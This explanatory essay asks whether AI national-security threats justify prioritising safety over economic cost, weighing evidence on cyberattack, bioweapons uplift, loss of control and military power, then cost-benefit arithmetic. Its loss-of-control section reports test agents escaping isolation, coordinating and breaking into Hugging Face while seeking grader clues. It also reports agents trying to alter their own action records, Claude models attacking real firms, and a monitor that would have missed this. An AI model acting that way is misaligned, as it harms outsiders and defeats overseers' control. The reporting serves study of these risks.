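# Why national-security threats from advanced AI are treated as a safety matter apart from economic considerations

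## What the argument claims

Governments treat advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a matter of both security and economic policy. Some researchers, officials and heads of AI companies argue that it endangers national security, and that this danger is reason enough to make AI safety a national priority, whatever safety measures cost the economy. Governments usually justify a regulation differently, by estimating that it will save more than it costs.

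The choice between these two approaches affects which officials handle the matter. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, told the UN Security Council that AI was the most important global security issue. *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban on AI bioweapons* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he named two main risks: misuse by people such as bioterrorists, and models that outgrow their developers' control. He thought both were serious enough to go before the Council, and not only before economic or technology ministries.

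### Terms

Advanced AI, or frontier AI, means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the more capable ones that people expect to follow. The boundary moves as models improve, so a government that wants to write rules needs a test for which models count. The United States set one in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order has the director of the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, decide which models count as a "covered frontier model", using a classified benchmark of their cyber capabilities. A model that was very good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would fall outside the definition.

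Superintelligence is a stronger notion, which *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Researchers still use the word in this sense, but it now also has an official meaning in Washington. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" in place of "AI", and the new term covers exactly the same technologies as the old one, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reported that some agencies were still writing "AI" in December.

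National security is the protection of a state's population, territory, institutions and freedom of action from severe harm. Freedom of action matters more for AI than it may seem, because a state can lose it without being attacked if a rival becomes strong enough to dictate terms.

The national-security argument draws on concerns about both safety and security. Safety is protection from harm that a system causes by accident or by its own behaviour, while security is protection from deliberate harm by people. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026) describes how agents built on OpenAI's models entered an Australian government health-statistics portal without authorisation, which was a safety failure. In 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulated Anthropic's coding tool to attack about 30 targets, which was a security failure. The first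 kind of failure calls for a better-behaved model, and the second calls for keeping bad actors away from the model. Anthropic's 2025 statement on the Paris AI summit listed both the misuse of AI by non-state groups and the autonomous risks of powerful systems as global security dangers.

The economic cost of safety measures consists of delay, computing power, and lost sales, growth or market position. As an example of delay, OpenAI cancelled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026 after internal tests. The company had been aiming for an October launch, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026), and its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said there was a tradeoff because a model that stays strictly within its instructions may also give up too early on hard tasks.

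A developer that has to retrain a model must pay for the computing power. Anthropic warns in its share prospectus, quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026), that capabilities discovered after release could force it to withdraw, retrain or modify models "at significant expense". The company has signed agreements for about $475 billion of computing capacity over the next decade. It cannot sell the capacity it uses to repair an old model, or use that capacity to build a new one.

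Security measures can also reduce revenue. Anthropic stated in February 2026 that it had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Governments can cause such losses too. After the US Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models in June 2026, the company disabled them for all customers until the restrictions ended, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

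In each of these cases a company bears the cost, while much of the benefit goes to people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders. Economists call such an effect on outsiders an externality. Because of it, governments would get too little safety if they waited for it to become profitable for companies. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for protecting frontier AI, therefore calls for public funding for security measures that no single company can justify commercially.

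### The argument in steps

The national-security argument goes further than that. Its claim is that the state should not make its decision wait on the sums at all. Set out in order, it runs:

1. Advanced AI can cause harms that states exist to prevent.
2. These harms are severe and hard to reverse, and money does not make them good.
3. A state should rank the prevention of such harms above ordinary economic gain.
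4. Therefore a state should give AI safety priority without first asking whether it pays.

People who make the argument often leave out the third line, perhaps because it seems too obvious to state, but the conclusion does not follow without it.

The claim that states exist to prevent certain harms is old and not very controversial. The eighteenth-century economist Adam Smith called the protection of society the first duty of the sovereign, as AdamSmithWorks' *Adam Smith on Militias, Standing Armies, and National Defense* (2024) explains. The claim that AI can cause such harms is much more disputed. Hendrycks and colleagues think it can, and name three sources: rival states that use AI to gain military dominance, terrorists who use it to make biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, and AI systems that escape human control. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025)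 describes a camp that dismisses superintelligence and sees an ordinary technology race, which matters for trade and military strength but does not require the kind of international coordination that nuclear weapons do. Someone in that camp can accept the third line and still reject the conclusion, because they don't think AI will produce the harms that line is about.

The argument relies heavily on its second line, which is about money. Somebody can pay for most of the harms that regulators deal with. If a warehouse burns down, the insurer pays and the owner rebuilds. Such compensation needs a victim who survives to receive it, a culprit rich enough to pay, and a court with power over both. An engineered pandemic could remove the first two. A rival state with what Hendrycks and colleagues call a strategic monopoly on power would answer to no court. In such cases, even a large economic gain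 beforehand could not be spent on undoing the loss.

Many AI harms are recoverable. The intrusion into the Australian portal was serious, and OpenAI apologised for its handling of it, but Australia can recover from it. The argument therefore applies only to the gravest harms, not to AI safety in general. A rule against misleading chatbots, for example, would still have to be weighed against economic considerations.

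The third line is a value judgment that is easy to overstate. "Without first asking whether it pays" means that a state first decides it must prevent the harm, and then looks for the cheapest adequate means, much as it does with an army. This doesn't oblige a government to pay any price for even a small reduction in risk. The premises are also only that AI *can* cause these harms. The argument doesn't establish how likely they are, or whether the ranking holds up once the costs are counted.

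### Priority and independence

The phrase "apart from economic considerations" can mean two things. On the priority reading, security matters more than cost, so the state should act even if safety is expensive. On the independence reading, the threat would remain a reason to act even if safety cost nothing.

These tests can give different results, because a concern can have priority without independence. Suppose for now that the only danger is that companies skimp on keeping AI systems under their operators' control because it is expensive. Engineers then find a free and perfect method of control, the companies adopt it, and the danger disappears. Someone who had urged the government to pay almost anything for control would have been right before the discovery, but would have nothing left to ask for after it.

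A hostile neighbour that is building a very powerful AI poses two dangers. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a state that loses control of its AI endangers everyone, and that a state that keeps control of a highly capable AI directly threatens the survival of its peers. The free method of keeping AI under control removes only the first danger. It may even make the neighbour more dangerous, since its system now reliably does what its generals want. There is therefore still a reason to act when control costs nothing. A finance minister could agree with all of this and still refuse to give up a tenth of the national income over it, because the security concern can be independent of economic considerations without taking priority over them.

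Free safeguards also do nothing if people choose not to use them, and a terrorist group would have a strong reason to remove them. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that other developers may not adopt similar safety measures, which would leave risks it cannot remove by itself, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

Evidence about the economic cost of safety bears on the priority reading but not on the independence reading. If safety is cheap, the priority reading is less necessary, because security has little cost to outrank. That reading becomes harder to defend if safety is ruinously expensive.

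### Priority for what?

Making something a national priority means putting it ahead of other issues in a state's attention, budget and use of legal powers. This does not settle whether the state should, for example, restrict AI, defend itself against AI, or try to build the most powerful AI first.

US Senator Bernie Sanders and a Texas Democrat have proposed a ban on developing superintelligence, with penalties comparable to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). By contrast, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called in 2024 for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people in all areas. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which quotes that call, warns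 that a project without enough caution could damage national security more than having no such project.

Executive Order 14409 covers both cyber defence and AI development. The White House told the military and civilian agencies to prioritise the cyber defence of their networks, and set up a clearinghouse to find and patch software vulnerabilities. It also wanted rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to have better defensive tools. The order made promoting AI innovation national policy, and in it the White House criticised "overly burdensome regulation" and stated that the section on frontier models did not authorise mandatory licensing. Developers can choose whether to show the government their most capable models before release.

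The four-line argument does not settle the choice between a ban and a crash programme. Its conclusion gives priority to AI *safety*, but it can easily be turned into a case for giving priority to AI itself. In 2025 Amodei called AI "the biggest threat and the biggest opportunity for national security" in a century, as Washington Technology's *Anthropic CEO sees 3 areas where policymakers can help with AI* (2025) reported. Anyone who stresses the opportunity will see a case for speed. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that once policymakers equate leadership in AI with national security, they have a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation. It also reports that large AI companies used this framing in their submissions to the US government's AI Action Plan.

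One remedy is to assess policies against each goal separately. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) give AI policies separate scores for safety and security, for national security and for industrial policy, among other goals. They also note that a policy can work by restricting an activity or by enabling it. A bill that funds chip factories and a bill that halts dangerous training runs may both have "national security" in the title, but separate scores would show that they have little else in common.

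### Defence and opulence

The idea that security outranks wealth is much older than AI. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith argued that free trade generally made a nation richer, but he allowed exceptions, including one for industries that the country needed for its defence.

Smith's example was the Navigation Act. Britain's defence depended on its sailors and ships, and the Act reserved trade with the British colonies for ships owned by British subjects, who also had to make up three-quarters of the crew. Foreigners who broke the rule forfeited ship and cargo. Smith acknowledged that foreign merchants who cannot easily come to sell will not come to buy either, so the nation pays more for its imports and gets less for its exports. He still judged the Act "perhaps, the wisest of all the commercial regulations of England", because he thought defence mattered much more than opulence.

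This is a clear example of the priority reading, because Smith works out the cost, admits that it is real, and ranks it below security. Writers still use his example this way. *Free trade vs national security*, from the IEA, a British free-market think tank, takes it to show that security threats are good reasons to forgo economic opportunities. But the Act is a slightly awkward precedent for AI safety. It built up British shipping and weakened the Dutch, the one naval power that Smith thought could endanger England, but it did not restrain a British industry that was itself dangerous. Smith's example therefore fits export controls and subsidies for chip factories better than it fits a pause in AI development.

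Scholars of international relations later drew a similar line between high politics, which concerns a state's survival, and low politics, which covers economic, social and cultural affairs. The terms probably date from the Cold War, when the atomic bomb made the distinction fairly clear. Classical realists, who see world politics as a struggle for power among states, attend only to high politics. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye argued in the 1970s that states had become so interdependent that the ranking no longer described how they behaved. In these terms, Amodei's appeal to the Security Council was a request to move AI from low politics to high politics. But AI does not fit neatly into either category. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei compared it both to nuclear weapons, which reshaped geopolitics, and to the industrial revolution, which reshaped economic and social life.

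If the industrial revolution is the better comparison, the ranking becomes less certain. A rival tradition treats economic strength as the basis of security, and Smith's second aim hints at this, since a state with no revenue has no navy. Hendrycks and colleagues hold a modern version of this view, although they want governments to treat AI as a national-security matter. They call economic security crucial to national security and argue that large numbers of tireless AI agents would do the work of a skilled labour force, so a nation's power would come to depend on how capable its AI systems are and how many advanced chips it has to run them on. They therefore want states to make such chips at home and depend less on Taiwan.

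Governments think this way too. At the UN, neither of the two leading AI powers put security above growth. The day before the Security Council meeting, Trump told the General Assembly that he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs Sound The Alarm On AI Risks At UN*. At the meeting, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked states to attach "equal importance to development and security", as The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reported.

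This tradition poses a problem for the priority reading. If a year's delay leaves a country with weaker cyber defences, or lets a rival overtake it, then part of the economic cost of safety is also a loss of security. The government must then weigh one security risk against another, and a rule that security comes first does not settle which risk to accept.

The ranking can still be partly justified, because not all wealth helps a state protect itself. Delaying an AI shopping assistant costs its maker money but hardly affects national defence. However, companies have a strong incentive to blur this distinction. Amazon told the US government in 2025 that technological dynamism and open markets served both the country's economic and security interests, and a lobbyist could make the same argument for almost any product.

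This does little to weaken the independence reading. A richer state may be better able to survive an engineered pandemic, but it still has reason to prevent one.

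## The threats the argument rests on

The national-security argument starts from the premise that advanced AI can cause harms that states exist to prevent. RAND, a nonprofit American research organisation, has listed five such harms, which its vice president Jim Mitre presented to a US Senate subcommittee in March 2025. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025) lists a sudden "wonder weapon", a broader shift in the global balance of power, nonexperts who learn to make weapons of mass destruction, AI systems that act on their own in the world, and the instability that a race for AI could cause.

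Mitre described what might happen and gave no probabilities. Companies and researchers have since published test results, a large laboratory experiment and accounts of several accidents, so it is now possible to judge parts of the list. But each threat requires a chain of steps from a capable model to harm on a national scale, and most of the evidence concerns the early steps.

### Cyberattack

To harm a whole country with a cyberattack, an attacker has to find a flaw in software that important systems use, write code that exploits it, get in before the owner installs a fix, and do damage that the owner can't quickly reverse. Finding and exploiting serious flaws used to require rare skills.

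In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled humans (Anthropic, 2026). The company did not release the model to the public. It gave access to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools.

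Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that after a month the partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks.

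Most of these counts come from companies that were checking their own code with a tool they had been lent. The results for open-source software are easier to judge because outsiders reviewed some of them. Anthropic ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects, and it flagged 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical. By late May, reviewers, nearly all of them from six independent security firms, had examined 1,752 of these. They found that 90.6% were real flaws but only 62.4% deserved the high or critical rating.

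Repairs went much more slowly. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. This was partly because little time had passed, since the industry customarily allows 90 days. But many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Until a flaw is patched, an attacker with a comparable model could find it by searching the same code. Anthropic expected other companies to have such models soon, and admitted that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. In June it extended the programme to about 150 more organisations (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

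The Glasswing numbers are good evidence for the first two steps of an attack but much weaker evidence of national harm, because an attacker who has found a flaw in a browser would still have much more to do to cause a power cut. The model can also help both attackers and defenders, and so far defenders have had access first. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, has warned that frontier AI could speed up both cyberattacks and cyber defence. Which side gains more probably depends on how quickly people install fixes.

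At a hearing on 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, relayed a more alarming claim about government networks. He said General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the National Security Agency and the Pentagon's Cyber Command, had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. If that were literally true, the evidence would come close to showing harm on a national scale.

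There are good reasons not to read Warner's remark literally. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* explains that the break-ins happened in an internal exercise, in which the agency's testers used the model to probe its networks. Shashank Joshi, who quoted the remark in *The Economist*, later wrote that the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions, and that he should have added caveats. Nobody has said publicly which systems the testers entered, and no government agency had confirmed the claim when International Business Times' *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* reported it. Warner was also arguing for mandatory testing of new models at the time.

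Governments normally keep classified networks separate from the public internet, so a foreign attacker would first have to reach them, which an internal test team may not have to do. The exercise may still have revealed serious weaknesses, but a senator's account of a private conversation about a secret test is weak evidence for any particular claim about how exposed those systems are.

### Biological and chemical weapons

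Mitre was concerned that AI could serve as a "malicious mentor", explaining each step to a nonexpert who could not have managed alone. To cause mass deaths, that person would have to choose an agent, get the materials, do the laboratory work, produce enough of the agent and release it, all without being caught. A chatbot can plausibly help with the knowledge these steps require. Mitre acknowledged that knowing how to build a weapon is not the same as building one, but he thought advances in related fields were making the building easier.

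The political scientist James Fearon also ranks this threat near the top in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He is less worried about states, which fear retaliation and the infection of their own people, than about individuals and small groups, which are harder to deter. He writes that if AI let anyone design, build and release a deadly and highly infectious pathogen, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try.

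Researchers can partly test whether AI gives ordinary people that ability. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, recruited in the summer of 2025. One group could use the internet but no AI, and the other could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies' automatic safety filters were off, so refusals by those filters can't explain the result.

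For eight weeks the participants worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had safety training but no protocols, and had to work out which materials to ask for. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

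This trial is the best public evidence on the question, but it offers limited reassurance because, with only nine successes in total, it could not have detected a moderate effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data were compatible with anything from AI cutting a novice's chance of success by three quarters to AI more than doubling it.

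Other measures suggested some benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

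Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the AI users' opinion of the models fell during the study. The models often gave wrong answers on a task that required exact genetic sequences. Later models could stop making this sort of error, but we can't tell from the trial whether they have.

The trial also leaves out several kinds of attacker. A trained biologist, or a small team with money, might gain more from AI than a beginner working alone, or might gain less because they already know the material. Participants also didn't have to obtain supplies secretly or produce anything in quantity, so even a large benefit in the laboratory would have helped with only the step between those two. The trial didn't cover chemical weapons. They don't spread from person to person, so an attacker needs far more material to cause the same number of deaths, and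 Fearon notes that production at that scale is difficult and easier for the authorities to detect.

Hong and colleagues note that frontier AI companies and governments have named biological risk from AI as one of the most important emerging risks to study. The trial measured what beginners managed to do with models that are now more than a year old, so it doesn't contradict that judgment. A company can reasonably take precautions with a newer model before anyone has shown that the model would help in a laboratory. But a government that cites such precautions as proof that AI can produce a bioweapon claims more than the evidence supports.

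### Loss of control

Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' intentions and people cannot reliably stop or correct them. For this to become a national emergency, a system has to pursue its task by unauthorised means, get past the technical barriers around it, gain access to other computers, reach something that matters to the country, and keep going after people notice. Until 2026, the evidence for most of these steps came from theory and staged tests.

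A real case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which AI agents have to exploit flaws in software. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart from each other and off the internet, but agents found a way to leave messages for one another through an internal service for installing software, and then used the same service to reach the internet. Over the following days they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and later into part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the incident a "warning shot" for the company and the world.

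Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the improvised message board, about 700 of which joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators took no payment. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they stated that, apart from the removals they noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

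The hundreds of agents that attacked Hugging Face were only trying to score well on a set of exercises. Many of the exercises may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from that group. Agents kept looking for ways to cheat. Many already had the answers they needed, but they assumed in their written reasoning that the automatic grader would also check how they got them, so they searched Hugging Face for clues about the grader. The version OpenAI was using made no such check, so the attack did not help their scores.

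OpenAI's training probably contributed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company found evidence that training may have accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour. In one run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings.

The human response was slow. In late May, an OpenAI team had noticed forbidden internet access and activity on a message board, but the people who dealt with a related outage in early July did not grasp what it meant and restarted the tests. The agents set up a new message board on 8 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents only on 20 July. The incident fits the first half of the definition of loss of control much better than the second, because OpenAI took almost two weeks to notice what was happening but was able to shut the agents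 down once it understood.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude models could have reached the internet. The review found three incidents, involving six runs, in which a model had broken into the systems of real organisations. The models had been told to attack fictional targets and that they had no internet access, but Anthropic and its testing partner had misconfigured the test environment and left it connected to the internet.

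One model attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and accessed several hundred rows of its data. Another published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems during the hour or so it was available. A third scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one, then stopped after its reasoning identified the target as real. Anthropic managed to contact two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

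Six runs out of 141,006 is roughly one in 23,500. AI should escape control much less often in ordinary use, because these models were doing hacking exercises without the usual safeguards. The figure was also an undercount, as Anthropic later discovered that the search had missed some transcripts, one of which contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious.

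In July Anthropic had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because the models' reasoning described the internet as part of a simulation. But after more work, it concluded in the same follow-up that this reasoning was biased towards whatever let the task continue. In one experiment, the company edited the transcript of Claude Mythos 5, the model that had published the malicious package, to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model mostly kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

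Anthropic then built a simulation of the situation. Claude Mythos 5 took seriously harmful actions in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The newer models took these actions only after correctly stating that the environment was a simulation, so it is hard to know how they would behave outside one. It is also worrying that an AI monitor that reads models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the reasoning's description of the environment as simulated.

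None of these cases involved a model with plans of its own. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. The OpenAI agents did look for ways to alter the records of their own actions, but in the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents' reasoning was always about fooling the automatic grader, not people. This is only partly reassuring, because a record that an agent can alter is less useful to investigators, whatever the agent's reason for altering it.

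These incidents are still far from a national emergency, which would take agents that persist after people try to shut them down and targets more important than a dataset host. But they show that AI agents can break out of a company's controls and attack outsiders without anyone telling them to, which people used to argue about in the abstract. They also show that the company may take days to find out.

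### A sudden shift in military power

The remaining threat is that one state gains such an advantage from AI that it can dictate terms to the others. Mitre describes two ways this could happen. A state might suddenly acquire a decisive weapon, such as a cyber capability that would leave the enemy unable to strike back after a single attack. Or AI might gradually shift military power toward the states that adopt it best, which need not be the states that invented it.

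To illustrate the sudden route, Mitre asked senators to imagine a company announcing that it had the equivalent of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of humans. Mythos Preview makes that more plausible than it seemed in 2025. But disabling a rival's forces requires much more than finding flaws in software. The attacker has to turn the capability into a working weapon before the rival can copy or counter it, and if the rival has nuclear arms, the weapon has to work almost perfectly the first time.

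Fearon's objection concerns that last requirement. He argues that nuclear weapons changed international politics because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, yet its nuclear forces make it quite safe from invasion. To remove that protection, an AI-enabled attacker would need either a first strike that destroys practically all of the target's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against the ones that survive.

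He thinks both are unlikely. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores at about the same time. Suppose, for illustration, that the attacker must destroy 100 weapons and has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the rest. The chance of destroying all of them is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. Even at 99.9% each, there is almost a one in ten chance that at least one weapon survives, and one may be enough to destroy a city. The attacker also can't rehearse the actual strike, so it would have little basis for trusting its estimate of these odds.

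A near-perfect defence has similar problems. The other side can add decoys, use missiles that change course unpredictably, or deliver bombs without missiles. It can also disconnect its nuclear command systems more thoroughly from outside networks, which would make the kind of cyber strike Mitre describes less effective. Fearon accepts that AI with a power like mind control over a country's leaders would defeat these countermeasures, but he considers that fanciful. More broadly, he argues that no policy makes sense if you allow for AI with any ability that physics permits.

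He concludes from this that neither the wonder weapon nor the shift in global power is likely enough to justify an intensive arms race or a preventive attack. He thinks the spread of dangerous weapons to nonexperts deserves more attention. He has no considered opinion on AI systems that act independently.

His argument is persuasive for the United States, China and the other nuclear powers, but less so for other countries. Most states have no nuclear weapons, and some have no ally that would risk a nuclear war for them. Fearon accepts that AI could help an attacker take territory from such states, or take less vital territory from a nuclear power. He also accepts that AI could make first strikes somewhat more likely to succeed, which might start a new round of nuclear arms-building even if no one attempts such a strike.

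Leaders may also act on false beliefs about AI. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe AI can do, whether or not they are right. A government that expects a rival to gain a disarming weapon soon could attack before that happens. This danger comes from fear of the weapon, so better information could reduce it.

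The evidence for all of this is reasoning from nuclear history and from what is technically plausible, not experiment. On that evidence, Fearon seems to have the stronger argument where both sides have secure nuclear forces.

### How the four compare

The evidence is strongest for cyberattack. Outside reviewers have confirmed the capability, and a state-sponsored group has already used AI in real intrusions. Loss of control comes second, because the incidents of 2026 are well documented but it takes more extrapolation to get from them to national harm. Biological weapons come third. They have the most carefully designed study, but it found that AI gave novices no significant help. The evidence is weakest for a sudden shift in military power.

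The national-security argument depends on harms that money can't repair, but the evidence is strongest for cyberattacks, the threat that is easiest to weigh in an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. Companies can usually patch software and restore data after a cyberattack, whereas nobody can reverse an engineered pandemic or easily undo military domination. Someone who wants to exempt the gravest threats from that comparison therefore has to rely partly on their severity, and argue that a small or unknown chance of such a loss is enough to justify the exemption.

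The threats also come from different actors. A shift in military power comes from rival states, which a government can try to deter, outbuild or negotiate with. Biological attacks are more likely to come from individuals and small groups. Threats of retaliation may not deter them, so governments have to limit access to dangerous models and materials, and prepare vaccines and treatments. Cyberattacks can come from either, and much of the defence is the same, since a patched system is harder for anyone to enter.

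Loss of control can start with a country's own companies. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to an American company, so deterring China would not have stopped them. A government can respond to this threat without anyone else's consent by setting rules for how companies isolate and monitor their models during testing. Mitre also recommends that it plan what to do if control fails. A rival's AI systems could also escape control, but a government has no power to inspect that rival's laboratories.

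## Whether the priority holds once costs are counted

Much of the benefit of a company's safety work goes to people outside the company, so its accounts are a poor guide to what safety is worth. Economists have instead tried to estimate the costs and benefits for the whole country. Their results support more public spending on safety if the spending is reasonably effective, but not every measure proposed in the name of security.

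### Why a company's accounts miss the harm

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a RAND paper, borrows the term "security externality" from research done after the 11 September 2001 attacks. It means that one firm's actions make other firms easier to harm. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of its customers' computers, and Jackson expects misbehaving AI agents to spread damage through similar connections. A careful firm also gains less from its precautions if the firms it is connected to take none, so each firm may wait for the others to act first.

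Courts can make a company pay some of the cost of the harm it causes, but victims can collect no more than the company owns, and its shareholders normally lose no more than they invested. Once the damage exceeds the company's assets, the company pays nothing more for a larger disaster.

Insurance could in principle fill this gap, because an insurer that had to pay for a disaster would charge careless developers more. But an insurer can pay for a house fire only because most of its customers' houses don't burn down in the same year. A disaster that hits all its customers at once could bankrupt it, and without a record of past disasters it can't work out a fair premium. Jackson notes that after the 2001 attacks there was serious concern that insurers would drop terrorism from their policies, and he sees similar uncertainty about AI. The US Congress responded to the concern about terrorism in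 2002 by having the government share the largest insured losses.

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in assets can buy a safeguard for $200 million. Without it, the chance of a disaster that does $1 trillion of damage rises by one in 1,000, adding $1 billion to the country's expected losses. But the company can lose at most its $20 billion, so its own expected loss rises by only $20 million. Skipping the safeguard therefore leaves the company $180 million better off on average, but the country as a whole $800 million worse off, even after counting the $200 million saved.

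In this example, a company worth more than $200 billion would buy the safeguard, because it would have enough to lose. That threshold rises if the disaster is larger and rarer. If the damage were $100 trillion and the added chance one in 100,000, the expected harm would still be $1 billion, but the safeguard would not pay for itself unless the company had assets of $20 trillion, more than any company has ever been worth. Liability is therefore least effective against the disasters that are central to the national-security argument.

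This argument is compatible with counting costs. It is an ordinary economic argument for government action, and economists who study AI risk accept it. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) writes that AI companies' actions have "huge externalities" and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research.

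### Putting a price on the risk

To compare a safety measure's benefits with its cost, a government must put a monetary value on reducing the risk of death. Economists call this the value of a statistical life. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to reduce their chance of dying this year by one in 10,000. Together they would pay $14.2 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The US Department of Transportation currently uses $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. Researchers estimate these values from surveys and from the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs.

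The basic formula is:

benefit = people at risk × value of a statistical life × reduction in risk

If a disaster would kill everyone in the United States, about 330 million people, a measure that makes it 0.1 percentage points less likely saves 330,000 lives on average. At $14.2 million per life, that is worth about $4.7 trillion, or $14,200 per American. If the disaster would kill only 1% of the population, the same reduction in risk is worth $47 billion.

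The formula leaves out damage to property and institutions, and it gives no value to people who would never be born. It also extrapolates from people who accept slightly higher pay for a slightly riskier job, and their choices are weak evidence of how they would value the survival of their whole society.

The formula counts only deaths, which is a more serious omission for a national-security argument. If a rival used AI to dictate terms to the United States and nobody died, the calculated loss would be zero. Someone could add a sum for lost independence, but its price can't be observed in a labour market.

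### What the money would buy

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply this method to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Their main risk estimates come from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk over a century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the combined risk is at least 17% per century, or about 1.85% per decade. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

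In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley propose a package that includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, steps to reduce nuclear risk, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to reduce the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

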